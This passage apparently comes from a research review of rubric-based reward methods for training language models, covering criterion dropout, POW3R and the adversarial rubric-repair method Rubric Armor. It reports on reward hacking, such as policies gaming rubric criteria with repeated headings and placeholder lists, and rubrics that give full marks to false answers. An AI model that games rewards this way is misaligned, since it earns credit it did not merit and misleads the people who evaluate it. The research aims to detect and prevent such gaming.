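Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement half the time. Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point margin comes from the setting with two runs of each kind and uses only the later pair. In the earlier pair, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

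POW3R does the opposite, shifting weight towards the criteria on which responses differ most. It had the lowest gold score of the medical runs with the largest policy, at 27.0 compared with 28.2 for the unmodified reward. Like ENCORE, POW3R computes weights from statistics, but ENCORE favours low-entropy ratings. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the criteria on which responses differ are also the ones the policy is learning to game.

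Checking the criteria one by one revealed problems that the training reward did not show. At step 600, the verifier accepted between 87% and 89% of the medical criteria for the largest policy, whether or not training had used dropout. The gold judge accepted 48.7% without dropout and 52.3% with half the criteria dropped. The difference was much larger on HealthBench's criteria for attention to the user's circumstances, where the judge accepted 31.3% without dropout and 44.0% with it. Without dropout, answers from late in training consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the late science answers reached the length limit.

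The gold judge still graded against a rubric, so these results show that dropout reduces unearned credit on the listed criteria, but not whether it helps with anything the rubrics omit.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the omissions in advance. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion of a draft rubric but contains a serious defect. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

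The team measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad response, accuracy dropped to 71.7%. The rubrics stayed short, with fewer than five criteria on one of the test suites, so the gain did not come from adding criteria.

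Three policies trained on 2,000 prompts with these rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The length-corrected win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the margin over the best competing rubrics was only 0.3 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect because it consists of better results after corrections for length and style. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies. Errors by the judge that confirms the defects can end up in the rubrics.

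One of their examples shows why it is hard to repair a rubric completely. A rubric for the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent, but an answer with the right continent and a false population would presumably still pass, as would one that adds a page of invented history. A general criterion against false statements would cover all of these cases, but the verifier would then have to check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than finding the word "Paris".
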